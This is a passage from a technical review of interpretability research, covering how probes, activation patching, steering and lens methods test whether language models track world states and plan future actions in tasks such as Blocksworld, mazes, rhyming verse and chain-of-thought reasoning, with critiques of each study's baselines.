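For the other two models, the probe result is weaker evidence than it appears. Emami and colleagues analyse only plans in which every action was valid. On the original problems, this excludes almost no plans. On problems with ten blocks, it excludes 96% of the plans by the model trained on walks without revisits. If a model makes an illegal move because it has lost track of the blocks, the analysis omits that plan. They propose examining the last valid step of failed plans, which would be a much better place to check whether the model had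 lost track of the blocks. They also did not test whether the models use the information that the probes decode.

### Facts that a planner can forget

A low probe score for a fact may mean that the model didn't need it. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) makes this idea precise with state abstraction, a concept from reinforcement learning. An abstraction φ treats two states as the same if they differ only in ways that don't matter for some purpose. A planner can discard more of the state when its purpose depends on fewer details.

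The test problem has a row of containers and an agent that can move left or right, grab objects and put them down. In one example, the agent stands at a basket with a creature and a letter in it. A bucket to its left holds a car and a key, and three containers to its right hold a beer, a coat and a crown. The goal is for the agent to hold the key and the letter, and for the beer to be in the crate with the coat. The next action is to grab the letter.

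| What the abstraction preserves | φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) requires that | Facts to keep in the container problem |
|---|---|---|
| How the world changes | each action has the same reward and leads to the same abstract states | the location of every object and of the agent, the objects it holds, and the goal |
| The value of each action | each action is equally good in both states | the agent's position, the objects it holds or can reach, the next object, and the containers still to visit |
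| The best action | the same action is best in both states | the next object and the direction to it |

To choose the next action, the planner needs to represent only that the letter is the next object and that it is within reach. To predict the results of any possible action, it must also represent the location of the crown, even though the crown never has to move. Only the abstraction that includes the crown's location could support a world model in the strict sense.

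The problems took between two and six actions to solve. Li and colleagues prompted several language models with worked examples, fine-tuned them on the task, and trained nonlinear probes on the last token's activation while each model was writing its plan. They rescaled the scores so that zero means no better than guessing labels at their usual frequency and 100 means perfect:

recovery rate = 100 × max(score − guessing score, 0) / (1 − guessing score)

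In a typical result, fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's success rate from 2% to 92%, but it improved the recovery of some facts much more than others.

| Fact | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Current location of every object | 8 | 9 |
| Objects the agent holds | 31 | 30 |
| Position of the agent | 59 | 99 |
| Objects within reach | 54 | 95 |
| Next object to move | 32 | 83 |
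| Direction to that object | 46 | 92 |

Probes could thus recover the next move and the agent's surroundings from the fine-tuned model's last activation, but hardly any of the wider state. Usefulness to the goal doesn't explain every score. A planner needs to know which objects it is holding, because it can put down only those, yet probes recovered this no better after fine-tuning.

A variation on the task gives stronger evidence that the goal determines which facts the model represents. The researchers normally included colours as a distraction. When they changed the task so that the agent had to paint objects, the recovery rate for which nearby objects still lacked a given colour rose from 0 to 38 in Llama-2-13B, while the rate for colour itself rose only from 0 to 2. The model seems to have represented the difference between the present state and the goal without representing all the colours.

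The missing locations were still available elsewhere in the network. In the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a probe on the activations at the words naming an object recovered its location almost perfectly, with a recovery rate of 96. Attention can retrieve the location from those activations when the plan requires it. However, this is not good evidence that the model updates locations as objects move. The initial description mentions each object next to its container, and a plan of six actions leaves most objects where they were, so the starting location would usually be the right answer. Scoring only the objects that had already moved would show whether the model updates their locations.

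Li and colleagues explain the success of the Othello probes with the same idea. They argue that the legal moves determine most of the board, so a network can't learn to predict moves without also learning the board. The first claim is too strong, because different boards can allow the same moves. But the colour of almost any disc can affect which moves are legal, now or later, so a network has much less opportunity to discard state information in Othello than in stories or container problems.

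They also tested whether training on less efficient plans would make the model store more of the state. Adding random legal moves to the training plans of Llama-3-8B slightly lowered the average recovery rate for facts about the wider world, from 31 to 27. This is consistent with the Blocksworld results, where the advantage of random walks appeared in the output probabilities but not in the validity probes. Both results suggest that random moves train a model to assign probability to a wider range of actions without necessarily making it store more of the state.

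### A map of a grid that is in the prompt

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid, including the walls, the goal and the agent's current position, so the model never had to remember or update the state. The model reasoned in writing, then chose one of four directions. The probes test how much of the visible grid the model encodes in a few later tokens.

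The researchers chose this design partly because a version that required memory had failed. When they hid the cells the agent had not yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B went back and forth, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends. Both models' reasoning focused on the current position and almost never considered earlier moves.

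For the fully visible grids, the probes took the coordinates of a cell and the activation of one of the last formatting tokens before the reasoning. They predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A nonlinear probe labelled around 70% of cells correctly, with a best result of 75.7% on grids 11 cells wide. A linear probe reached 39.1% on the same grids.

The linear probe used by Arghal and colleagues could not have reproduced the map however the model encoded it, so its failure is not evidence for their conclusion that the encoding is nonlinear. The probe adds one contribution from the activation to another from the coordinates, so it can assign each label only to a single unbroken patch of the grid, not to scattered walls. A fair test would train a separate linear probe for each cell, as the Othello studies did for each square. The nonlinear probe's score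 also needs a baseline, such as the score of a probe that receives only the coordinates. That probe could correctly label the outer wall, which makes up a third of an 11-by-11 grid.

The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence because they vary from grid to grid. The nonlinear probe usually labelled the agent's and goal's cells correctly, but it often gave neighbouring cells the same labels. The model evidently encodes the approximate positions of both, since the most probable cell for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

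After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the activations shift from describing the space to selecting the next move. But probes could estimate the distance to the goal to within about three steps both before and after reasoning. A simpler explanation for the decline may also be that the model can attend to its written conclusions after reasoning, so it has less need to encode a map in later tokens.

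The researchers next tested whether the model's mistakes were consistent with the grid decoded by the probe. For each move, they computed the best actions on the true grid and on the decoded one. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The researchers attribute these mistakes to the model acting on an inaccurate picture of the grid.

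The comparison with the true grid makes this doubtful. Averaged over the five grid sizes, the model's moves were optimal on the true grid 86.9% of the time, so the decoded map predicts its moves slightly worse than the true grid does. Depending on grid size, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid. Errors in the probe would produce this pattern. When the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But more candidates also make more moves count as optimal, so some improvement was inevitable.

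In a small causal test from the same study, the researchers moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid and transferred activations between the two versions. Transferring a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Transferring all layers at once did change it, whether at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. Replacing all layers at the grid's tokens is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, so this result does not show that the model uses the map the probes decode.

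### Decoding several moves at once

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves from the activations of three tokens. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to predict the next. They scored it by the share of cases in which the first N moves were all correct.

Using activations from before the reasoning, the best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. It got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, the first six in 5.0% and the first seven in 3.8%. With activations from after the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time and did better for sequences of up to four moves. For five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better results.

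The score for the first move after reasoning is low, given that the model has almost always settled on a move by then. The researchers did not use the action's probability as a measure of uncertainty because it was close to one after reasoning. The choice was therefore available to the model, probably in the text it had just written, but the probe could not fully recover it from the three tokens.

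The steep fall in accuracy with N is also easy to misread, because one wrong move makes every longer sequence wrong. A fall from 41.5% for one move to 7.3% for five means that the decoder gets each further move right about 65% of the time when the earlier ones were right. For the sixth and seventh moves, the figures are 68% and 76%. The decoder does not appear to get worse with each move, although the sequences it still has right by then are probably the easiest ones, such as straight corridors.

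Random guessing at 0.25^N is too weak a comparison because a path often continues in the same direction. A decoder that knew the first move and assumed no turns would do much better than chance. The researchers point out that a four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one, whereas they would expect the larger decoder to do better if it were solving the maze itself. But with only 3,000 training trajectories, the larger decoder may have learned less well. The scores show that some information about later moves is present, possibly just the general direction of the goal. The next section covers probes for future actions in Blocksworld, which address this more directly.

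### Readability along the plan

None of these results shows how well a model keeps track of the state as a plan gets longer. The main Blocksworld figures pool plans cut at random steps, so they can't show whether a fact is easy to read after one action but unreadable after five. The container study also averages over steps, and its plans have at most six actions. In the grid study, the prompt describes the current state before every move, so the model never has to carry the state from one move to the next. The decoder in that study measures look-ahead distance rather than plan depth.

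Even with scores split by step, a single probe for all steps could still mislead, because the encoding may change along the way. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, found such a change in QwQ-32B. The model solved 96% of four-block puzzles, but only 35% when they replaced the usual terms with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. As it reasoned about the reworded puzzles, its activations for different words with the same role grew more similar, levelling off at around 7,000 tokens. These activations encode the meaning of the actions and predicates, not the positions of the blocks. But if encodings of the state shift in a similar way, a probe trained early in a text could fail later even though the model still encoded the state.

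Two studies of other tasks come closer to the missing measurement. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave Qwen3-8B a small file system in which messages reported that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked. They measured how well linear probes separated locked from unlocked files using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. When the model did not reason, the probes scored between 0.83 and 0.97 if the last written value was still correct, but between 0.47 and 0.69 after an odd number of changes, which makes that value wrong. Across all cases, a classifier that saw only the words of the text had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, close to the probes' 0.79. Much of what the probes read may therefore have been the last written value rather than an updated state.

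*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter language model that had to track a hidden counter without writing out any reasoning, and varied the number of steps. On a counter with five values, a linear probe on the original model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.61 after 8 steps, where chance is 0.20. Even after the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the counter, its recovery score fell as the number of steps grew. By 24 steps, the score was between 0.13 and 0.25 on every counter with three or more values.

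These declines may not carry over to Blocksworld. A lock that flips and a counter that advances both change relative to their old value, so they are harder to track than Blocksworld actions, which name the new arrangement outright. The missing Blocksworld experiment would keep the number of blocks and the plan length fixed, include plans that went wrong, and break down the probe's score on each predicate by the number of actions since that predicate last changed. If the model retrieves facts on demand, a probe for "B on C" should do well just after an action that names those blocks and poorly afterwards. If the model maintains a running state, the probe's score should hardly depend on how long ago the blocks were stacked.

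## Probing for actions and outputs that have not been written yet

A model in the middle of a plan needs some record of where the blocks are now, and it may also have selected some of its later moves. In the three-block example, all the blocks are on the table after step 2. The next action is to pick up B if the goal is A on B and B on C, but to pick up A if the goal is B on A and A on C. A probe for the current state should give the same output for both goals, while a probe for the next action should give different outputs.

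When a puzzle has only one best plan, the present state and the goal determine every later action. A probe for later actions, like a probe for the present state, therefore measures how much of the computation the model has already done. Probes for future actions and outputs are especially vulnerable to shortcuts because future text is often easy to guess.

### Guessing the future without a plan

The simplest shortcut for a probe is a regular format. If a model lists the links of a route on numbered lines, the line after 12 starts with 13, and a probe can predict that from the current line number. A probe can also guess more easily when there are only a few likely answers, especially if one of them is correct most of the time.

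A probe can also predict a future state from information in the prompt, even if the model has not looked ahead. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether Gemma-4-31B represents the path it does not take. Each prompt described a small graph with two branches and asked for the first move. Just before the model answered, a probe had to choose from six candidates the second state on the branch the model was about to reject. Each graph had two matched versions, and the probe had to be right on both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% for guessing and 19.5% for a simple classifier that received seven features of the text and the model's choice. If the probe had scored 15%, that would have looked like good evidence of look-ahead without the classifier for comparison.

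The low score doesn't show that the model lacked the information, because Sion later found that the probe's representation of the candidates was too weak to recover even some labels printed in the prompt. An exploratory follow-up had a different flaw. A probe that could identify the state on the chosen branch could find the other state by elimination. On graphs that prevented this, accuracy was 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

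### Eight tokens ahead in prose and in verse

Ma and Rui measured how far ahead probes can predict ordinary text. They had Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models continue 1,200 passages. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of these to predict the token k places ahead, and tested them on the other 200. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. The baseline used only the overall frequency of each token. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it matched the baseline at every layer.

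This is a useful control, but the probes had little training data. The 200 test passages yielded about 21,000 predictions, so the training passages probably yielded about 105,000. A linear probe on Qwen3-32B has nearly 780 million weights, so with that little data it could easily miss a weak signal.

English uses "a" or "an" depending on the sound of the following word, so a model has to anticipate that word to choose the right article. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested for this anticipation with a probe that maps an activation to a predicted later activation, which the model's own output layer then turns into a word. Just before the article, the probe's top-five agreement with the model about the following word peaked at around 90% in the late layers, far above its agreement at matched random tokens. The model therefore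 forecasts the word before producing the article, though the word is only two tokens ahead.

Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead. If the first line ends in "fright", the second must end in a word like "night". In Ma and Rui's couplets, this word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text. The comparison favors the couplets because far fewer words rhyme with a known word than can appear in ordinary text.

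Within the couplets, probes at the line break did better than probes at the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, only the largest model had a clear gap. Probes at the last word of the first line also did well, as expected, since that word determines the rhyme. The model may simply have copied this information to the line break through attention, without using it later.

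Ma and Rui took an activation from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear", inserted it into a prompt whose first line ended in "fright", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". Averaged over five such pairs of prompts, replacing the activation at the first line's last word worked well in the largest model of each family. Replacing it at the line break had a clear effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. In that model, replacing the activation at the last word stopped having an effect around layer 30, where replacing it at the line break began to work, with a peak success rate of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break accounted for most of the line-break effect.

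The other large models seem to use on-demand retrieval for the rhyme, attending back to "fright" when they generate the rhyming word. Anthropic's interventions on rhyme planning in Claude, covered in the next section, gave a result closer to Gemma-3-27B's.

### Blocksworld actions up to five steps ahead

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, looked for future actions in Blocksworld plans. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, to fill in the missing colours in a plan such as this one:

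- pick up ____ (white)
- stack white on top of ____ (table)
- pick up ____ (gray)
- stack gray on top of ____ (black)

On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61% and 63% of plans correctly. The researchers trained probes on 320 correct plans and tested them on another 80. The table gives the best linear-probe accuracy (%) in Llama-2 for each future colour.

| Read at | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
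|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 85 | 95 | 70 | 72 | 51 |
| Step 2 | – | 81 | 78 | 55 | 52 |
| Step 3 | – | – | 81 | 89 | 69 |
| Step 4 | – | – | – | 71 | 64 |
| Step 5 | – | – | – | – | 80 |

Probe accuracy averaged 80% one step ahead, 82% at two steps, 65% at three, 62% at four and 51% at five. Accuracy improved through the early layers, and the probes could read future colours from the middle and upper layers. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones.

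The steps in this table differ in type as well as distance. Odd steps name a block to pick up and even steps name a place to put it, and one may be harder to predict than the other. The colour at step 5 was easier to read at step 3 than at step 4, which contradicts the claim by Men and colleagues that accuracy rises as the target gets closer. Some answers are also easy to find in the prompt. In the example, white starts on top of gray, so gray is free once white has moved, and the goal includes the words "gray on black". The study gives no baseline for future colours. Uniform guessing among six colours and the table would be right 14% of the time, but a classifier that sees only the descriptions of the start and the goal would be a fairer comparison.

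The same study probed the current arrangement by predicting what lies directly above and below each block. These probes did worse at step 6 than at step 2, while on the same plans the probe for the last colour improved from 51% at step 1 to 80% at step 5.

The decline in probe accuracy for the present arrangement is hard to interpret as the model losing track of the blocks, because it filled in every one of these plans correctly. Near the end of a plan, the model may need only a few facts to finish. A probe that had partly learned to copy the initial arrangement would also get worse as more blocks moved.

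The fill-in format limits what the study can show about planning. The text supplies the type of every action and names the block being stacked, so the model never has to choose either. The researchers also supplied the correct earlier steps, so none of the plans went wrong. They conclude that models encode a few future decisions when planning succeeds, but they didn't probe failed plans, so they can't show that this look-ahead is related to success.

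In their one causal test, Men and colleagues hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model's attention, then revealed one at a time. Revealing only the colour from step 2 raised the probability of the right colour at step 6 by 0.24 in Vicuna, but by only 0.04 in Llama-2. They interpret the result as evidence that the model looks beyond the next step. But a model that worked out only the next action would also need the earlier moves, because they determine where the blocks are now.

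### Final answers during a chain of thought

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models as they reasoned in writing. At each token of the chain of thought, they tried to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. To predict a word k places ahead from an activation h, the probe computes

h′ = GELU((h + eₖ) A) B, then p = softmax(h′ L)

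The vector eₖ encodes the distance. The matrix A compresses the activation to 256 numbers, GELU, a smooth nonlinear function, transforms them, and B expands the result. L is the model's own output matrix, which stays frozen. For the final answer, the probe omits eₖ.

The researchers used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained on their tasks with reinforcement learning. Three of the 12 tasks require explicit step-by-step composition. In Parity, for example, the model must say whether a given digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. Five tasks involve mathematics or logic, and four mainly test knowledge or reading. For Parity, the table shows the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer, where guessing gives 0.50.

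| Digits still to count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Probes could not read the answer with one digit left to count, although that digit was in the prompt. Even a nonlinear probe failed, which makes the result more convincing. The result also fits Qwen3-32B's behaviour, as the model got only 46.8% right when it had to answer without reasoning.

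A chance score on this probe is compatible with perfect tracking of the present state, because the probe tests look-ahead. The printed examples show the running total in the model's written reasoning. In those examples the target digit fills about half the places, and in such lists, knowing whether the count so far is odd or even gives almost no information about the final answer. To predict the answer one digit early, the model would have to look up the last digit and add it to the total.

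In Cycle, another compositional task, the model has to decide whether two points in a list of links lie on the same loop. Here too, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, probes could partly predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Much of the written reasoning is unnecessary for these questions. On the common-sense set, Qwen3-32B answered 77.6% correctly without reasoning and 82.3% with it, while guessing would score 20%. The early probes still did worse than the model's direct answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the probes detect a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a planned argument, but imperfect probes could also explain the gap.

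The probe's early predictions are reliable when its confidence is high. When it was very confident within the first five tokens, the researchers skipped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer directly. They did this on 16.2% of common-sense questions and never on Parity, and average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The other two targets show how regular text can be mistaken for a plan. In the trained model, the correct token was among the probes' top five guesses more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. The probes could predict further ahead on Parity and Cycle, where the model writes in a repetitive format. They also predicted the total length of the reasoning well on Parity, because counting a longer list takes more text. They predicted it poorly on Cycle, where the length depends on the route between the two points, which the model has not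 yet traced.

### Measuring shared information

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training a probe on future tokens. They measured the mutual information between a model's activations on the prompt and the activations from which it later produces each token. For two variables A and B, this is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

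summed over all pairs of values. If A and B are two fair coins that always land the same way, the mutual information is one bit. If they are independent, it is zero.

Activations have too many possible values to count directly, so the researchers trained one network to assign each set of prompt activations to one of 256 codes and another to reconstruct the activations from the code. They did the same with 64 codes for the last-layer activation that produced each later token. They could then count how often each pair of codes occurred together. They expressed the results as a share of the largest value and compared them only within an experiment.

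The study trained small GPT-3-style models on two kinds of data. In sentences from an artificial grammar, where most rules are local, the information that the model's activations shared with upcoming tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In path-finding problems, where the model had to write a route through a graph, the shared information did not decline steadily. In the shorter problems, the prompt activations shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first.

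The model may work backwards from the goal, as the researchers suggest, but the second node is also the easier one to find. Only two nodes in these graphs connect to the goal, one on each correct route, so a single lookup narrows the choice to two.

A second experiment tested whether the model also represents an alternative correct route that it does not write. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the prompt activations' mutual information with this route and with a decoy that never reaches the goal. It was 7.6 times as high for the alternative as for the decoy on short routes, and 1.45 times as high on long ones. For models trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 and 1.8. The study found no consistent advantage for either type of training.

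All of these ratios are above one, so the activations distinguish the alternative from the decoy, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model considered both routes. The last intermediate node of the alternative route connects to the goal and no node on the decoy does, so the ratio could rise if the activations only marked the goal's neighbours. On the long routes, the researchers calculated the information separately for each node and then averaged it. This average can't show whether the model represents those nodes as a connected route.

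The compression also loses a lot of information, which could easily include a detailed plan. In the short problems, it reduced an average of about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried ordinary probes on the grammar task. A nonlinear probe that received all the prompt activations predicted the next token clearly better than chance, but did not do so for any later token. Another probe, trained to predict later activations, had similar errors however far ahead it predicted. The researchers call these results inconclusive, partly because the probes' inputs are so large and partly because a probe's score depends on how much its target varies.

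A simplified version of their example shows the second problem. Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 10, Y₁ is always 0, and Y₂ equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads X predicts Y₁ perfectly, even though X contains no information about Y₁. The probe makes many errors on Y₂, which shares 1.66 bits with X.

This is a good argument against comparing raw scores, but a baseline largely solves the problem. If H(Y) is the average loss from guessing by frequency alone, then

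H(Y) − probe's cross-entropy loss ≤ I(h; Y)

The probe gains nothing for Y₁, since both terms on the left are zero, but it can gain up to 1.66 bits for Y₂. A weak probe may still understate the shared information, but its score no longer rises just because the target is predictable.

### Comparing the horizons

Some probes predict a property of the whole response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used prompt activations to predict six such properties in models including Llama-3-8B. These included the length of a response, which of four animals would appear in a story, and which of five answers the model would choose after explaining itself. The probes beat random guessing, but the study did not compare them with a classifier given only the prompt's text, or test whether the models use this information. Accuracy for the animal fell in the middle of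 the response and rose again near the end. The researchers interpret this as a shift from global to local planning, but they trained the probes on prompt activations, so accuracy may have fallen because the encoding changed as the model wrote.

| Study | Task | Model | Unit of distance | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | ordinary text | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | tokens | no better than baseline at 8 | token frequency |
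| Ma and Rui | couplets | the same families | tokens | rhyme readable about 8 ahead in the largest models | probes later in the same couplet |
| Men and colleagues | Blocksworld | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | actions | 80% at 1, 51% at 5 | none given |
| Xu and colleagues | Parity | Qwen3-32B | digits left to count | 0.51 at 1, 0.94 at 0 | 0.50 for guessing |
| Xu and colleagues | common-sense questions | Qwen3-32B | position in the reasoning | answer partly readable in the first few tokens | 20% for guessing |
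| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | artificial grammar | small GPT-3-style model | tokens | about a fifth of the initial value at 10 | largest value in the experiment |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | path-finding | small GPT-3-style model | nodes on the route | no steady decline over 2 to 4 nodes | largest value in the experiment |
| Dong and colleagues | properties of a response | Llama-3-8B and others | whole response | above baseline from the prompt | random guessing |

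The rows can't be ranked from shortest to longest horizon, because a token, an action and a reasoning step involve different amounts of uncertainty. In ordinary text, each of the next eight tokens may be uncertain. In the Blocksworld format, the next blank is also several tokens away, but the text in between is fixed and only one colour is uncertain. An action five steps ahead can therefore be many tokens away but depend on only a few choices.

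Converting these look-ahead distances to tokens would not make them comparable. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and a line break as one token while Gemma uses two, so the same word is at a different distance in different models. The length of a reasoning step varies even more. On Parity, Qwen3-32B wrote about 6,400 characters per problem and the trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 1,700, so one digit of look-ahead covers nearly four times as much text in Qwen3-32B.

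The studies also score their probes differently, using exact accuracy, top-five accuracy or a share of the largest mutual information. Reporting every probe's gain over a frequency baseline in bits would make the scores easier to compare, but the distances would still be in different units. For the grid-world decoder in the previous section, the unit is a move to a neighbouring cell.

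## Interventions that test whether the stored state is used

Many claims about world states in language models rest on an argument with three parts:

1. A probe can decode the state from the model's activations.
2. Therefore the model represents the state.
3. Therefore the state guides what the model does.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model stores the state or uses it. The probe may compute the state itself, as Liu's decoder did, or rely on something correlated with the state. A model can also store information it never uses, such as the upcoming rhyme that probes found at the line break in most of Ma and Rui's models.

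Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, distinguish three claims about a fact, each with its own test. A fact is weakly decodable if a probe reads it correctly on new examples of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe stays correct when the researcher changes the input so that the fact changes. It is steerable if editing the activation to change the probe's reading makes the model act as if the new reading were true.

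The model π0.5 controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe at its lowest layer explained 95% of the variation in how much of the task remained. However, the probe's output hardly changed when the instruction named an apple while the arm was moving a pear, so it had evidently learned to predict progress from the images alone. A probe also trained on swapped instructions did respond to them, but it explained only 33% of the variation on ordinary examples.

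### Patching, steering and erasing

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In the box story from the first section, which ends with "Box 2 contains the", the last operation moves the apple to Box 2. In a second version, it moves the coin there instead. The researcher runs the model on the second version and saves the activation at one layer and one token, such as the full stop after the last operation. The researcher then runs the model on the first version, replacing the matching activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "apple" to "coin", something in that activation helps determine the answer.

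Even when a patch changes the model's answer, the cause may not be a record of Box 2. Patching copies the whole vector, which may also carry the information that the coin was the last object mentioned. A failed patch is even harder to interpret, because the model can still attend to the word "apple" in the unedited part of the text. This could explain why patching single layers never changed an action in the grid-world study.

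Steering changes the activation along one direction only. For a linear probe that computes w·h + b, Bhardwaj and colleagues raise the reading by an amount Δ with

h′ = h + Δ w / ‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4) and Δ = 1, this adds (0.12, 0.16) to h, and the probe's output rises by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. The output rises whether or not the model uses the stored state, so only a change in behaviour counts as evidence that it does. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no such change in π0.5. They moved the reading forward by a fifth of the task at the lowest layer, but probes at the higher layers gave the same readings as before, and the arm's actions came no closer to those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable. That conclusion is too broad for a test of one direction at one layer, especially since this was the layer where the probe's reading did not depend on the instruction.

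Successful steering can also mislead. A large enough change to the activations may produce the target answer through a direction that the model never uses on its own. If the researcher picks the target, the change may also supply the information it was meant to reveal. Adding random vectors of the same length is a useful control. The Othello board edits are also convincing because they produced the whole set of legal moves on the edited board, which crudely steering the model towards one answer would not do.

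Erasing removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction v:

h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

If performance falls after the direction v is erased, the model probably needed something along v, as Tang and colleagues found with their removal tag. The drop is weaker evidence if erasing other directions of similar strength lowers performance as much. If performance doesn't fall, the model may have a second copy of the fact, or a later layer may rebuild it.

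### Two steps in a single pass

A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in one pass, without writing "Texas" down, if some layers map Dallas to Texas and higher layers look up the capital of whichever state they receive. It could also have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" together go with "Austin".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an internal step that represents Texas. When the researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the edit would not have changed its answer.

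Texas is a fixed fact that the model retrieves, so this isn't full state tracking. But silent state tracking also needs the result of one step to reach the layers that carry out the next. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Biran and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first hop can resolve in a layer too late for the second hop to use it. Suppose that Texas becomes available at layer 60, but only layers 40 to 55 can look up a state's capital. The model then can't use Texas to find the capital unless it writes "Texas" out.

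In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured where Claude Opus 4.5 carries out the steps of a calculation. They gave it the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged activations over prompts where the first sum had that other value, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. They did the same for 42 and 49, and checked at which layers each edit produced the answer implied by the new value.

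| Value replaced | Where the edit changes the answer, as a share of the model's depth |
|---|---|
| 21 | around 71% |
| 42 | around 79% |
| 49 | the last few layers |

Replacing 21 had no effect at lower or higher layers, presumably because the model has not yet computed the sum at lower layers and has already used it at higher ones. The first result appears so late that, at eight percentage points of depth per step, there would be room for only about three more steps. This estimate extrapolates from one prompt, and a model might start earlier on easier sums or combine steps in pairs, as the permutation models did. Still, it suggests that even a large model may have room for only a few silent steps.

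Rhyming verse can be used to test whether a model uses a stored word that it has not written yet. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects possible rhymes before it begins a line of verse, and that these candidates shape the line. Gurnee and colleagues later tested this by editing a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced its internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the ending became "morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned word was already influencing the text leading up to it.

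Where Claude stores the plan is less certain than in Gemma-3-27B, because the researchers edited every token and not just the line break.

### A lens made from average effects

The exchange of "fight" for "light" used a tool called the Jacobian lens. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples. It relies on an estimate of how a small change to an activation would, on average, change what the model says at that point or later:

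J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer l, token t)

The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change at layer l and token t alters the final activation at token t′. Gurnee and colleagues average it over every t, every t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Averaging is meant to cancel the use to which one particular passage puts a direction and leave its general tendency to make the model say a given word. To read an activation h, they compute

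softmax(W norm(J h))

where W is the model's own output matrix and "norm" is its usual rescaling step. The result is a ranking of all the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary. Each of them also has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of WJ.

The logit lens, an older tool, applies W to the activation without J. It works well in the late layers but gives mostly noise in the earlier ones. The tuned lens adds a map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer but miss the intermediate steps.

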